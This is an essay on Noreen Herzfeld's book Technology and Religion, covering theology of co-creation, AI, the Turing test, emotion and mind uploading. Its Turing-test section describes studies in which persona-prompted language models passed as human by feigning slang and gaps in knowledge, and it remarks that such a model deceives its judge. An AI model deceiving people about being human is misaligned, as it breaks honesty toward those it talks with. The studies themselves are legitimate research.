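# Noreen Herzfeld's Technology and Religion (2009) on artificial intelligence, robots and cyberspace

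## The book and its view of humans as co-creators

*Technology and Religion: Remaining Human in a Co-Created World*, by Noreen Herzfeld (2009), is a short book on how Jews, Christians and Muslims might judge new technologies. Herzfeld is a professor of theology and computer science at St. John's University in Minnesota. Templeton Press published the book as the third title in its Science and Religion Series and issued an e-book in 2011. Kristina Kays noted in a 2010 review of the book that specialists in the sciences write the series for a general audience.

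The book grew out of lectures Herzfeld gave in Christian and Islamic settings in Sarajevo, according to *A Review of Technology and Religion*, on Metanexus. She had spent a semester there as a Fulbright scholar, teaching for the University of Sarajevo's faculties of philosophy and Islamic studies. Those audiences probably explain why the book discusses Islam, although its main theological authorities, Karl Barth and Reinhold Niebuhr, are both Protestants.

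Herzfeld's interest in artificial intelligence (AI) predates the book. In a podcast interview for the Beatrice Institute, *Transcript for Episode 67*, she recalled teaching AI to computer science students and wondering why people want a computer that resembles them, when computers are most useful for what humans do badly. She spent a sabbatical on the question as a computer scientist but made no progress. The phrase "in our image" reminded her of Genesis, and she took a doctorate in theology to pursue it. Her first book on the subject, *In Our Image*, appeared in 2002.

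*Technology and Religion* has five chapters. The first, "Of Morals and Machines", explains what technology is and how religion bears on it. "Healing or Enhancing?" deals with genetics, drugs and bionic bodies. Chapter 3, "Cyberspace on Our Minds", covers AI and cyberspace, with sections on human and artificial intelligence, computer games, and online relationships. "The New Alchemy" covers nanotechnology, genetically modified crops and energy, and the last chapter is "Technology Goes Global". The section on AI takes up about a dozen of the book's roughly 140 pages. Robots appear earlier, in chapter 1's argument about whether technology is morally neutral.

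### What technology is, and three ways of misjudging it

Herzfeld opens by comparing a rechargeable solar flashlight with China's Three Gorges Dam. Both meet a need for power, but they affect the people around them differently. In rural Africa, where few people have electricity, the flashlight lets children study at night, frightens off thieves and replaces smoky kerosene, and family life goes on much as before. The dam was to produce as much power as eighteen nuclear plants and reduce China's dependence on coal, but it had displaced 1.3 million people by the time she wrote, and its reservoir would flood as many as 1,300 archaeological sites.

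Herzfeld bases her definition of technology on the Greek word *techne*, which means craft, art or knowledge. She finds three elements in it: tools, the processes by which people use them, and a social context. A society develops its technologies, and they in turn shape the society. Modern technology can also replace nature as well as shape it, a power that ancient craft mostly lacked. She explains this with an example from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. A carpenter who builds a chair works with what is already in the wood, and the chair will rot as a log would. Plutonium, by contrast, never returns to the uranium from which engineers derived it.

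Herzfeld rejects three common attitudes to technology. One is optimism, represented by Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft. He told world economic leaders that advances in science, technology and medicine had made the world better. He concedes that they have also brought social and economic problems, but he expects further technology to solve those too. Herzfeld objects that people with a stake in a technology talk almost exclusively about its benefits.

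Bill Joy, a leading figure at Sun Microsystems, represents the alarmed view. In a 2000 article in *Wired*, he warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were converging with "no plan, no control, no brakes", and he called for a moratorium. Herzfeld replies that Joy "asks the impossible", because societies all over the world would have to give up the short-term benefits of several technologies at once. This objection concerns feasibility and leaves open whether Joy is right about the danger. Her earlier answer to him, in *Creating in Our Own Image* (Herzfeld, 2002), was that readers should not panic because achievements in AI had always lagged far behind the predictions. That reply has lost most of its force as AI has progressed. The 2009 reply has aged better because it does not depend on the pace of research.

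Even so, "impossible" may be too strong. In a later encyclopaedia article, *Theology and Technology*, Herzfeld reports that governments have pressed for a general moratorium on human germline therapy, the editing of genes that pass to future generations, and that a laboratory in China drew international condemnation in 2018 for editing a human embryo without authorisation. This restraint was incomplete and covered only one technique, whereas Joy wanted restraint over three whole fields.

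The remaining attitude is that technology is neutral. On this view, a surgeon and Jack the Ripper can both use a knife, and only the user is good or bad. Herzfeld responds with the example of a robot, whose human programmer cannot understand and foresee every action it will later take. She concludes that modern technology possesses "a certain amount of agency".

The example does not support so strong a conclusion. A programmer's failure to foresee what a machine will do reflects the limits of the programmer's knowledge, and many unpredictable things, such as the weather, are not agents. Herzfeld acknowledges that the case might seem extreme, and her later statements are more careful. In the encyclopaedia article, she writes that technology has no intrinsic power or will, though it shapes how people wield power. In a 2020 lecture, reported in The Chautauquan Daily as *St. John's University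 professor Noreen Herzfeld warns against serving technology* (2020), she reserved "true agency" for a machine that could reason about its own actions and change course if it judged them unethical.

Herzfeld's argument that technology is not neutral does not depend on the robot having agency, because her other examples support it without that assumption. Guns in a conflict make deaths more likely, whatever anyone intends. Henry David Thoreau could refuse to ride the railroad but still had to see it near Walden Pond. The Muslim philosopher Muzaffar Iqbal observed that he could no longer make the pilgrimage to Mecca by camel, as his grandfathers had. Herzfeld admits that few people want the camels back, but she argues that a new technology often removes the old one as an option for everybody, including those who never chose the new one, and that people tend to notice the loss only afterwards.

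If technologies are not neutral, and it would be a mistake to accept or reject them all, people need a way to choose among them. The French thinker Jacques Ellul listed 76 questions to ask about any technology, which Herzfeld prints in an appendix, but she doubts that many people would take the time to go through them. She thinks religious traditions can supply a shorter list because they preserve earlier generations' thinking about what human beings are and what they should value.

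### The image of God

Herzfeld starts from the first chapter of Genesis, where God makes human beings in the divine image and gives them dominion over the other creatures. She begins with a creation story because she sees technology as a fundamentally creative activity that brings order to the material world. Genesis does not explain what the divine image is, but Herzfeld finds two clues in the text. The words "male and female" suggest that the image belongs to humans together as well as individually, and the grant of dominion appears twice in three verses.

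Theologians have interpreted this passage in very different ways. Herzfeld sorted their interpretations into three groups in 2002, and she uses the same groups in the later encyclopaedia article.

In the oldest account, the image of God is a capacity that each person has, usually reason. Most Christian writers up to the Reformation connected the image with the intellect in some way, under the influence of Greek philosophers who thought reason the most godlike human faculty. This account assumes that a quality such as reason exists apart from anything a person does with it. Critics say the account is static and leads almost inevitably to a split between mind and body.

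Gerhard von Rad, a German scholar of the Old Testament, understood the image of God as a task. He preferred to translate the phrase as "*as* the image of God", so that the whole person is the image, not just some part. The Hebrew word for image, *selem*, can mean a material object such as a statue. Kings in the ancient world set up statues of themselves in provinces they did not visit, as a sign of their claim to rule. Von Rad argued that God similarly places humans on earth as representatives who uphold God's claim to it. Herzfeld explains that von Rad saw chaos as the great threat to creation in Genesis 1, and humans join God in holding it back, in part by developing technology.

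This reading carries a danger that the historian Lynn White described in 1967. He argued that the biblical grant of dominion had encouraged Christians to seek unlimited mastery over nature and so helped cause the ecological crisis. Von Rad's defenders can answer that God's deputies have no right to ruin what they govern on his behalf. That is a fair reply about the text's meaning, but White was writing about how Christians had acted on it, and Herzfeld concedes that in practice dominion has too often been less than benign.

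Karl Barth, a Swiss Reformed theologian, understood the image of God as relationship. He argued that when God says "Let us make", God cannot be speaking to a court of angels, because whoever God addresses is to take part in creating, and only God creates. He concluded that the plural refers to God, whom Christians understand as a Trinity, three persons in one, so relationship exists within God before there are any humans. Barth read "male and female" as the human counterpart of this relationship, which means that people live in God's image when they live in relationship with God and with one another. Herzfeld stresses that the image lies in the relationship itself and not in a capacity for relationship, so no individual can possess it alone.

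Few Jews or Muslims could accept the first half of that argument, since it rests on the Trinity, and this matters for a book addressed to all three faiths. But Herzfeld's own comment on "male and female" leads more directly to something like Barth's conclusion. If the verse describes the image as something humans have together, then relationship is plausibly part of it, whatever one believes about God's inner life. Many Christian theologians have also disputed Barth's use of the difference between the sexes as the model for all human relationship.

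According to Metanexus, chapter 1 relies on both von Rad and Barth. Herzfeld combines them in a warning on page 15 that dominion without a relationship to God, to other people and to the rest of creation can have "unforeseen and disastrous results". She keeps the task that von Rad describes and makes relationship the condition for carrying it out well. In the encyclopaedia article, where she cites that page, she draws the warning from the chapters of Genesis that follow the creation. In the story of Cain and Abel, a conflict between farming and herding ends in murder. The builders of Babel stop understanding one another. Noah's ark, by contrast, is a technology that saves both humans and animals, perhaps because Noah has a covenant with God. But after the flood, God also permits Noah to kill and eat the animals he has saved.

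Herzfeld returns to Barth later in the book, applying his four conditions for a genuine meeting between persons to life online.

### Created co-creators

The "co-created world" of the subtitle recalls the Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner's description of human beings as "created co-creators", a phrase he coined in the early 1980s and developed in *The Human Factor* (1993). In *The Created Co-Creator*, Peterson (2004) explains each part of the phrase. Humans are *created* because they do not bring themselves into being, and they inherit their genes, parents and culture. They are also *creators* because they cannot avoid making decisions and have some real freedom in making them. The prefix *co-* means that they work with God as partners and not simply as subordinates.

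Peterson explains the "co-" in "co-creator" by comparing Hefner with J. R. R. Tolkien, who called the human artist a "sub-creator". A sub-creator works within someone else's plan. As Peterson reads Hefner, the future has no blueprint, and humans are as responsible as God for how creation turns out.

Herzfeld illustrates Hefner's idea of humans as "created co-creators" with the discovery of a vaccine, in which human creativity provides the means for God's purpose of healing. She also reports the standard objection that calling humans co-creators comes dangerously close to claiming equality with God. Hefner qualifies the term with "created" to stress that humans are creatures among other creatures and do not stand above the rest of nature, which is his answer to White. The word also signifies that they depend on God for their existence.

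The word "created" probably does not answer the objection. It explains where humans come from, but the objection concerns how much authority they have once they exist, and Peterson's reading gives them a great deal. A better defence draws on an old distinction between making something from nothing and continuing to shape what already exists. The theologian Ted Peters uses it in *Creating an AI Co-Creator?*, a 2023 interview with Hefner on Patheos. On this view, only God creates from nothing and humans share in the continuing work, so nothing they build could make them God's equals.

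Hefner himself has sometimes blurred the line between humans and God. Peters quotes a 2022 essay in which Hefner suggests that humans who serve God's purposes more and more perfectly will end up "functioning as God", though they may not be God. Similarly, the essay claims that robots that serve human needs well enough will function as humans, and the co-creator will then have created a co-creator of its own. Hefner insists in the interview that function is not identity. A dog that fetches a beer from the refrigerator has performed a human function but is still a dog. This is unlikely to reassure critics who already dislike calling humans co-creators. Hefner also recalls that the philosopher Holmes Rolston denounced the co-creator idea at a conference in Amsterdam as a threat to the environment.

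The idea of the co-creator runs through the 2009 book, above all in chapter 1, but the Metanexus reviewer thought that Herzfeld left it unfinished and named Hefner among the writers she could have discussed. Her explicit account of Hefner comes from the encyclopaedia article. She had discussed the term earlier in "Co-creator or co-creator? The problem with artificial intelligence", a chapter in *Creative Creatures*, edited by Görman, Drees and Meisinger (2005). She has since voiced doubts about the deputy model taken alone. In the 2020 lecture, The Chautauquan Daily reported, she said that some biblical scholars go too far when they see humans as God's deputies on earth.

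### Jewish and Muslim views

Herzfeld's 2009 book traces what Judaism, Christianity and Islam share in their approach to technology to the opening chapters of Genesis. This fits Jews and Christians, who both read Genesis as scripture, better than it fits Muslims, whose own scripture gives a separate account of creation.

Jewish writers have found a mandate for human making in Genesis itself. The account of the seventh day ends, in Genesis 2:3, with Hebrew words that literally mean "that God created to do". Rabbinic commentators took the extra verb as a sign that God left the world incomplete so that humans could finish it. *A Jewish Theological Perspective on Technology (Orthodox)*, in the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, explains that completing creation is therefore the purpose of human life and technology is the means. This is close to Hefner's idea, but it is easier to defend against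 the charge of presumption because humans who finish the work are doing what God left for them to do.

Jewish tradition also offers a warning in the golem, a clay creature that a learned man brings to life with Hebrew letters. About sixty years ago Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, described the computer as a modern golem. *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes his caution that such a creature may have a "dangerous tendency to outgrow that control" which its maker has over it. Herzfeld's robot raises a similar worry, since its programmer cannot foresee all it will do. Scholem, however, saw the danger in what the creature might become and did not need to decide whether it was an agent. Both Scholem's golem and the argument from the unfinished world come from authors other than Herzfeld.

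The 2009 book includes Iqbal's remark about the camel and, according to the Metanexus reviewer, mentions the Muslim philosopher Seyyed Hossein Nasr in a discussion of sin in the last chapter. The closest Islamic parallel to von Rad is verse 2:30 of the Qur'an, in which God announces that he will place on earth a *khalifa*, a word translators render as deputy, vicegerent or successor. The angels ask whether God will put there someone who will do harm and shed blood. The verse thus combines the appointment of a human deputy with a doubt about that deputy, much as Herzfeld does with dominion. Muslim scholars have written little on what this implies for AI. *Islam and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press collection, calls the existing literature sparse.

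### The Amish questions

Herzfeld takes a practical test from the Amish, a Christian community in North America known for its caution about modern devices. She gives three questions they ask before adopting a technology (p. 18, as quoted by Metanexus). Does it bring tangible benefits to the community or to individuals in it? Does it change the individual's relationship to the community? Does it change the nature of the community itself?

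The questions seldom have a simple yes or no answer. In her 2020 lecture, Herzfeld pointed out that the Amish use telephones but do not put one in every home, where it would discourage people from talking face to face. *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, in the MIT Press Reader, describes a mobile version of the same compromise. In one settlement, members of a work crew share a deliberately bulky "black-box phone". It has no texting or internet, and everyone nearby can hear the conversation.

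A household robot can illustrate these questions, though the example is not Herzfeld's. Suppose the robot can lift a frail old man out of bed, cook his meals and chat with him. The benefit is tangible, since he can stay in his own house and his daughter can keep her job. His relationship to the community also changes, because the neighbours who used to bring dinner no longer have a reason to call. He may see fewer people than he did when he needed more help. The last question concerns the whole street. Once most households own a robot, the habit of helping one another may fade, and then, as with Iqbal's camel, a neighbour who does not want a robot or cannot pay for one has nobody to ask. A community that reasoned like the Amish might still accept the robot on certain conditions, such as sharing one among several households and using it for lifting but not for conversation.

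The questions address whether a technology changes a community, but not whether the change is for the better. A disabled woman who has had to depend on unkind relatives might welcome the same independence that counts against the robot in the old man's case. Deciding between the two cases requires a view of which relationships are worth protecting, and that view has to come from Herzfeld's reading of Genesis.

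Someone also has to be in a position to answer these questions. Among the Amish, that is usually the local church district of some sixteen to twenty households, which formally considers such matters twice a year, as Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand*. Most buyers of a household robot belong to no such body. Each household would decide separately, which makes the third question hard to answer because no single purchase changes the neighborhood.

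## What the book says about artificial intelligence, robots and the soul

Chapter 3 turns to the mind, where Herzfeld again emphasises relationship. *Cyberspace on Our Minds*, an abridgement of the chapter that she authorised, begins with a comparison that both computer scientists and brain researchers like to make, that the brain is like a computer's hardware and the mind is like its software. If the comparison is right, it is natural to ask whether a computer could have a soul. Herzfeld thinks nobody can answer that without a clearer idea of what intelligence is, so she looks at how engineers have tried to build it.

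### Three approaches to intelligence

Early AI researchers defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems. Most were mathematicians, and they took geometry as their model. Geometry starts from a few axioms and basic objects, such as points and lines, and they supposed that human thought similarly combines basic facts into complex ideas according to rules. This approach, symbolic AI, soon did well at chess, chemical analysis and medical diagnosis, which involve few kinds of object and strict rules.

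Symbolic AI failed at things a child finds easy, such as recognising a face or understanding a simple story. Herzfeld explains that the programs lacked common sense, the huge store of background knowledge that people use without noticing, and so they failed when a problem went beyond their subject. They were also inflexible. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Ten years later its successors still played only chess, while Kasparov had become a politician and presidential candidate in Russia.

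This was a sound criticism of symbolic AI, but it does not apply to what most people now call AI. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text, without anyone writing separate rules for each subject. The same model can discuss chess, a children's story and Russian politics. This method does not clearly fit any of the chapter's three approaches, since it is neither symbolic AI nor the work of a robot exploring the world.

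Exploring the world is central to embodied intelligence, which Herzfeld describes as the ability to act within an environment. Every program has a body of some kind, since even Deep Blue ran on a bank of supercomputers. Her examples suggest, however, that a human-like intelligence requires a human-like body. People think of a location in two dimensions because they walk rather than fly. A dog walking the same route as a person gathers quite different information with its nose. A cyclist who began to calculate force and balance would probably fall off. She also quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who argued that much human knowledge exists outside anyone's head, for instance in the shape and heft of a hammer.

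Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought that symbolic programs failed because they had no contact with the real world. He built robots that act on what their sensors detect. The first ones resembled insects. He later built the humanoids Cog and Kismet, which learned a few of a baby's skills by interacting with people. Herzfeld admits that none of these robots came close to human intelligence. She also mentions the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that looks for dirt, avoids stairs and plugs itself in to recharge. She writes that one might argue it shows as much intelligence as many animals do when they avoid hazards and forage. This comparison overrates the Roomba, since most animals also have to escape predators and find mates, in places that nobody has prepared for them.

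### Libet's experiment

Herzfeld argues that intelligence needs a body even when people plan a vacation or form a political opinion without moving. She cites an experiment that the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet published in 1983. In her account, subjects recorded when they decided to move a finger, and sensors showed that a nerve impulse was already travelling from brain to finger roughly half a second before they knew they were going to move. She concludes that the subconscious mind and the body had started the movement without the conscious mind.

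Her account gets the timing wrong. *Do We Have Free Will?* (Libet, 1999), the article she cites, reports that an electrical change in the brain, the "readiness potential", begins 550 milliseconds before the act. Subjects became aware of their intention 350 to 400 milliseconds after that change began, about 200 milliseconds before they moved. Half a second is therefore roughly the gap between the brain signal and the movement, not the shorter gap between the signal and awareness.

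Libet's original 1983 paper, *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, describes the readiness potential as a slow shift in voltage on the scalp, not an impulse travelling to the finger. Herzfeld also leaves out Libet's conclusion that his results did not rule out free will, because the conscious mind could still veto the movement in the time left before it began.

Other scientists have since questioned whether the signal shows a decision. Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that brain activity fluctuates at random and that a person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. On that view, the slow build-up before a movement is partly noise, and the conscious decision may come at the crossing. *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, a 2019 review, adds that this may not restore a role for conscious choice, because it is unclear what the decision contributes if the crossing is random. Another 2019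 study found readiness potentials before arbitrary choices but not before deliberate ones. That result is awkward for Herzfeld, because planning a vacation is a deliberate choice, unlike twitching a finger on a whim.

Even without these problems, the experiment would show only that unconscious brain activity comes before some conscious decisions, not that planning depends on having legs or thumbs. The examples of the cyclist and the hammer are better evidence for embodied intelligence.

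### Relational intelligence and the Turing test

Herzfeld gives most weight to relational intelligence, an idea she credits to the British mathematician Alan Turing. As she describes the test he proposed in 1950, an interrogator passes written questions into a room and tries to tell from the replies whether a human or a computer is inside. The machine counts as intelligent if the interrogator is wrong as often as right. Herzfeld takes this to mean that intelligence is relational, since people judge one another's intelligence by talking. She adds an argument from the computer scientists Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who held that speakers make and accept commitments as well as exchange information, so understanding both depends on social ties and creates them. She concludes that "intelligence has meaning only in encounter", which closely resembles Barth's view of the image of God as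 relationship.

Turing gives Herzfeld less support than she thinks, because people may discover intelligence through conversation even if it exists without it. A doctor learns about a headache by asking the patient, but the patient had the headache before the appointment. Winograd and Flores help her more, because a promise requires another person.

Herzfeld wrote in 2009 that no computer had "come close to passing the Turing Test", which was fair then but is no longer true. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators exchange text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then say which was human. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games. They prompted some of the models to adopt a "persona", that of an introverted young person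 who uses slang and knows internet culture. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

Turing forecast that by 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction, not the standard for passing. Herzfeld's standard, an even split between right and wrong identifications, is much harder to meet.

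| System | Interrogators chose the machine | Interrogators chose the human | Within Turing's forecast? | Reached an even split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% | Yes | No |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | No | No |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% | No | No |

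Turing's forecast was undemanding, since even ELIZA missed it by only seven points. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from an AI. The results varied with the interrogators. The undergraduates identified the human slightly more than 70 percent of the time when the models had no persona. They picked LLaMa with a persona as the human in 45 percent of games, which was not significantly below chance.

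Five minutes is a short conversation, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 fifteen-minute games. Interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona in 59 percent of its games and LLaMa in 56 percent, while ELIZA fell to 17 percent.

A sceptic could still object that the researchers contributed to the result by writing the persona. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) largely avoided this problem by asking a model to write its own instructions. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, without a time limit, and predicted that Finns would detect it. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The sample was small, and the researchers told the model how long the human's answer was, which may have helped it. They also note that some other versions of the test have given different results. Still, a machine has now met the book's standard in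 two languages.

It is less clear that this shows the machine is intelligent. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of the first games Jones and Bergen ran, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won because they made mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

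The outcome also depends on what the judges believe about machines. Finnish judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 rounds and were right in two of them. This makes the test relational in a sense, but not in the sense Winograd and Flores meant, because a model that pretends to be a Finnish student deceives the judge and makes no commitment to anyone. A game of deception cannot settle whether a computer could enter into a true relationship with human beings, which Herzfeld wrote "remains to be seen".

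The tests are also relevant to embodied intelligence. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. But Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experience were among the least effective ways to catch a machine. They suggest this is because the models were trained on a great deal of writing about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. A model may need a body less than Herzfeld supposed, at least for conversation, because it can draw on the writing of people who have bodies.

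### The argument from emotion

Relationships require emotional intelligence, and Herzfeld argues that thought itself requires emotion. She cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients had injuries to the parts of the brain that govern feeling. They could no longer make effective decisions, even about what to have for lunch. She also cites the psychologist Joshua Greene, who found that the brain automatically produces a negative emotion when a person thinks about hurting someone. Greene's data suggest that psychopaths reason badly about such choices because they lack this response.

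Machines had made some progress with emotion by 2009. Rosalind Picard at MIT had shown that a computer could recognise it in a face or a tone of voice, and Cog and Kismet could express fear, amazement or pleasure. But Herzfeld thought that no machine actually felt anything. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence requires the ability to make effective decisions.
2. Effective decisions require felt emotion.
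3. Machines can recognise and express emotion but cannot feel it, because feeling requires a degree of self-consciousness that current machines lack.
4. Therefore current machines lack something that intelligence requires.

The second premise is the weakest. Damasio's patients show that human brains use emotion to decide what matters, but not that every possible decision-maker must. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without emotion, by giving each chess position a numerical score and choosing its moves accordingly.

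In 2009, Herzfeld could have answered that chess is a special case because ordinary life has no score. That answer is much weaker in 2026. AI systems now complete long, open-ended tasks such as writing software, which requires choosing among many possible approaches, and they hold conversations that people mistake for a human's. If these systems feel nothing, then these tasks and conversations do not require feeling.

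Herzfeld could reply that intelligence means more than performance, and that a machine is not intelligent unless something matters to it. This position is coherent, but Damasio's evidence would no longer support it, because his patients lost the ability to perform. It would also conflict with her use of Turing, whose test measures only performance. Alternatively, some machines may feel, and no agreed test could rule this out. Most likely, though, emotion is one way of making good decisions and machines use another. Her argument is more convincing as a claim about relationships, because a machine that recognises grief may choose the right words but does not share the grief if it feels nothing.

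### The soul as information

Herzfeld observes that computers have revived Cartesian dualism, although comparing mind and brain to software and hardware might have been expected to end it by tying the mind to a physical machine. People now shop, talk and play in places where their bodies hardly seem to matter, and some hope to leave the body behind altogether.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that people would become software, moving their minds from one computer to the next and living for ever if they were careful to make backups. The physicist Frank Tipler expected the universe to stop expanding and collapse into an "omega point", where all information would come together, including the information that made up everyone who ever lived. Each person could then live again, although Herzfeld notes that Tipler is vague about how. Astronomers have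 since found that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which counts against such a collapse.

Herzfeld argues that Kurzweil's and Tipler's views are consistent with the position that a person is purely physical, although they appear to disagree with scientists who hold it. The biologist Francis Crick wrote that a person is "nothing but a pack of neurons". If what matters about the neurons is the information they store, then something else could store it. A soul that was first thought to depend on the body therefore becomes separable from it. DeLashmutt (2006), in *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, had earlier made a similar criticism of Kurzweil and Tipler for reducing a person's spiritual, material and social life to patterns that a machine could decode. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, likewise finds that such writers value the mind and regard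 the body as a hindrance to it.

Herzfeld objects to cybernetic immortality mainly because it differs from what Christians hope for, which is a resurrection of the body. Paul describes the risen body as new and different, whereas a computer would merely prolong life in the present creation, which Christians believe will pass away. She quotes the physicist and theologian Robert Russell: "Immortality does not just mean more time." She attributes the phrase "of the body" to the Nicene Creed, but it comes from the Apostles' Creed. The Nicene Creed refers to the resurrection of the dead, so the slip does not affect her argument.

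Herzfeld also fears that contempt for the body will spread to nature and to women. She asks what use people would have for the natural world, or for babies, if they could live as data. She notes drily that neither Kurzweil nor Tipler wants to give up sex, though both treat it as self-gratification rather than part of a relationship. Her point about nature is less certain than she suggests, because uploaded minds would still depend on electricity and working machines.

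The theological objection shows that copying a mind is not Christian resurrection, but it does not show that the copied person would fail to survive. Somebody afraid of dying might gladly accept mere continuation. Christians also face a version of the same problem. If God gives a dead woman a new body, something has to make her the same woman and not a replica. Believers can answer that God guarantees this, but if so, a new body does not by itself rule out survival.

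Kurzweil has since offered a better defence than the promise of backups. Faruque (2026) sets out this defence in *Immortality through AI?* before criticising it. Kurzweil first imagines an electronic copy of a living person's brain, which he calls "You 2". The copy has all the person's memories and may well be conscious. But the original is still there, and the two immediately begin to have different experiences, so Kurzweil accepts that You 2 is somebody else.

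Kurzweil then imagines surgeons replacing the brain a little at a time with digital parts that do the same work. The patient stays awake and notices no difference, and there is never a second person. Living brains replace their own materials all the time, and nobody thinks this kills the person. He concludes that a person survives as long as the brain's information and function continue without a break.

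This is a serious reply to Herzfeld, but it implies, as Herzfeld suspected, that the soul is not just information. The fully digital brain at the end works exactly as You 2 does, yet Kurzweil calls one the original person and the other a stranger. Since both contain the same information, the difference must lie in how each brain came about. A backup that somebody switches on after a death then looks much more like You 2 than like a survivor.

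Faruque, a scholar of Islamic philosophy, rejects Kurzweil's view for a different reason. He explains that Islamic philosophers held consciousness to be the self's direct presence to itself, which exists before any particular thought. If they were right, no pattern of information could reproduce consciousness, because a pattern only represents things. Faruque shares Herzfeld's dislike of Cartesian dualism and her belief that people exist in relation to society and nature. He complains that Kurzweil's future is "hyper-individualistic". But he also calls consciousness fundamentally non-physical, whereas Herzfeld wants to bind the mind more closely to the body.

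Faruque's argument is useful in a discussion among several faiths because it does not depend on the resurrection, but it relies on a theory of consciousness that Kurzweil would deny. Faruque also argues that future computers will still only move electric charge and follow their programs blindly. Brains run on electrical signals too, so this does not explain why brains can be conscious and computers cannot. According to Metanexus, Herzfeld's full chapter contrasts immortality in cyberspace with the hope of new life in monotheistic religions generally, but the reasons she gives in her abridgement are mostly Christian.

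Herzfeld ultimately suggests that whether an embryo or a computer has a soul is the wrong question, because it assumes that a soul is a separate thing. She thinks the soul is probably meaningless outside a web of relationships with other people and the environment. This view avoids dualism, but doctors and legislators still have to decide how to treat an embryo, and they would now need to know which relationships count.

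### Machines that complement people

Herzfeld argues that an artificial intelligence with a separate identity, acting by itself as a replacement for human intelligence, is "the wrong model". In her view, people need machines that work with them on tasks they cannot do alone.

She derives this advice from the relational nature of intelligence, but the inference is doubtful. If intelligence exists in encounter, a machine that took part in enough encounters might count as intelligent. Her observation, from her years of teaching AI, about what computers are most useful for is a better basis for the advice. The advice is also hard to reconcile with her respect for the Turing test. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of "substitutability", meaning whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. They warn that machines could take over jobs that consist of short conversations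 and could also displace human company. An engineer trying to pass the test would be building the kind of machine that Herzfeld advises against.

Whether a machine complements or replaces people often depends on how people use it. Suppose a program writes up doctors' notes. One clinic may let its doctors spend the extra time with patients, while another dismisses a third of its doctors and keeps appointments as short as before. Herzfeld therefore addresses her advice to employers and governments as much as to engineers.

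Her other conclusion is a warning that people may become more like machines. She takes it from Jaron Lanier, a programmer and critic of digital culture, who suggested that if a computer ever passed the Turing test, it might be because people had changed rather than because the computer had grown smarter. He thought this already happens on a small scale whenever people adapt their behaviour to software: "we make ourselves stupid in order to make the computer software seem smart". Herzfeld sees the same tendency in society's obsession with quantifiable data. She also cites the ethicists Joanna Bryson and Phil Kime, who argued that people identify too closely with computers and so undervalue emotion and art.

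The recent tests give Lanier only partial support. Interrogators could usually tell people from ELIZA, so people have not become indistinguishable from every machine. The successful models also had to become much more like people, using slang and feigning gaps in knowledge. But the tests took place in a chat window, where Jones and Bergen limited each message to 300 characters and half of the five-minute games had eight messages or fewer. People now conduct much of their social life in similar windows. A machine can pass for human more easily there than in person, and people chose to move many of their conversations there before any machine could pass.

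## What the book says about games and relationships in cyberspace

Chapter 3 moves from artificial minds to the places where people play and make friends through computers. Herzfeld writes that people project their minds into distant or fictional realms and have experiences there "that form us as persons". She sees the appeal, and quotes Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, in which someone who has just got out of bed can appear online beautifully dressed and made up. But if life online forms people, it matters what kind of people it forms, and she thinks religion should have a view on that.

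### Religion and the physical world

Herzfeld argues that religion is anchored in the physical world, although some people call it "otherworldly", so a technology that changes how people perceive the world will very likely change religion too. She supports this with two Christian texts and a Muslim one. In John 17:15, Jesus asks God not to take his followers out of the world but to protect them from the evil one. Pope Paul VI wrote in 1975 that the church stays in the world as a sign, "simultaneously obscure and luminous", of Jesus's presence. Muhammad rejected monasticism and expected his followers to lead active lives, not to sit in the corner of a mosque waiting for prayers.

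All three texts warn against withdrawing from society, which is different from leaving the body behind. A teenager playing an online game, for example, may have plenty of company. Herzfeld's belief in the resurrection of the body would give her a more direct reason to value physical life. If her objection to cyberspace is that people withdraw into it, she has to show that they fail to engage with one another there, and she tries to do so by criticizing games and online friendship.

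### Violent games

In the book, Herzfeld finds hyper-individualism and loneliness in video games, according to Metanexus. She had set out her reasoning at length in an earlier magazine article, *Video shootout* (Herzfeld, 2004). It begins with a crime in her Minnesota home town, where a fifteen-year-old boy took a pistol to school and killed two classmates. The media quickly noted that he was an avid video game player.

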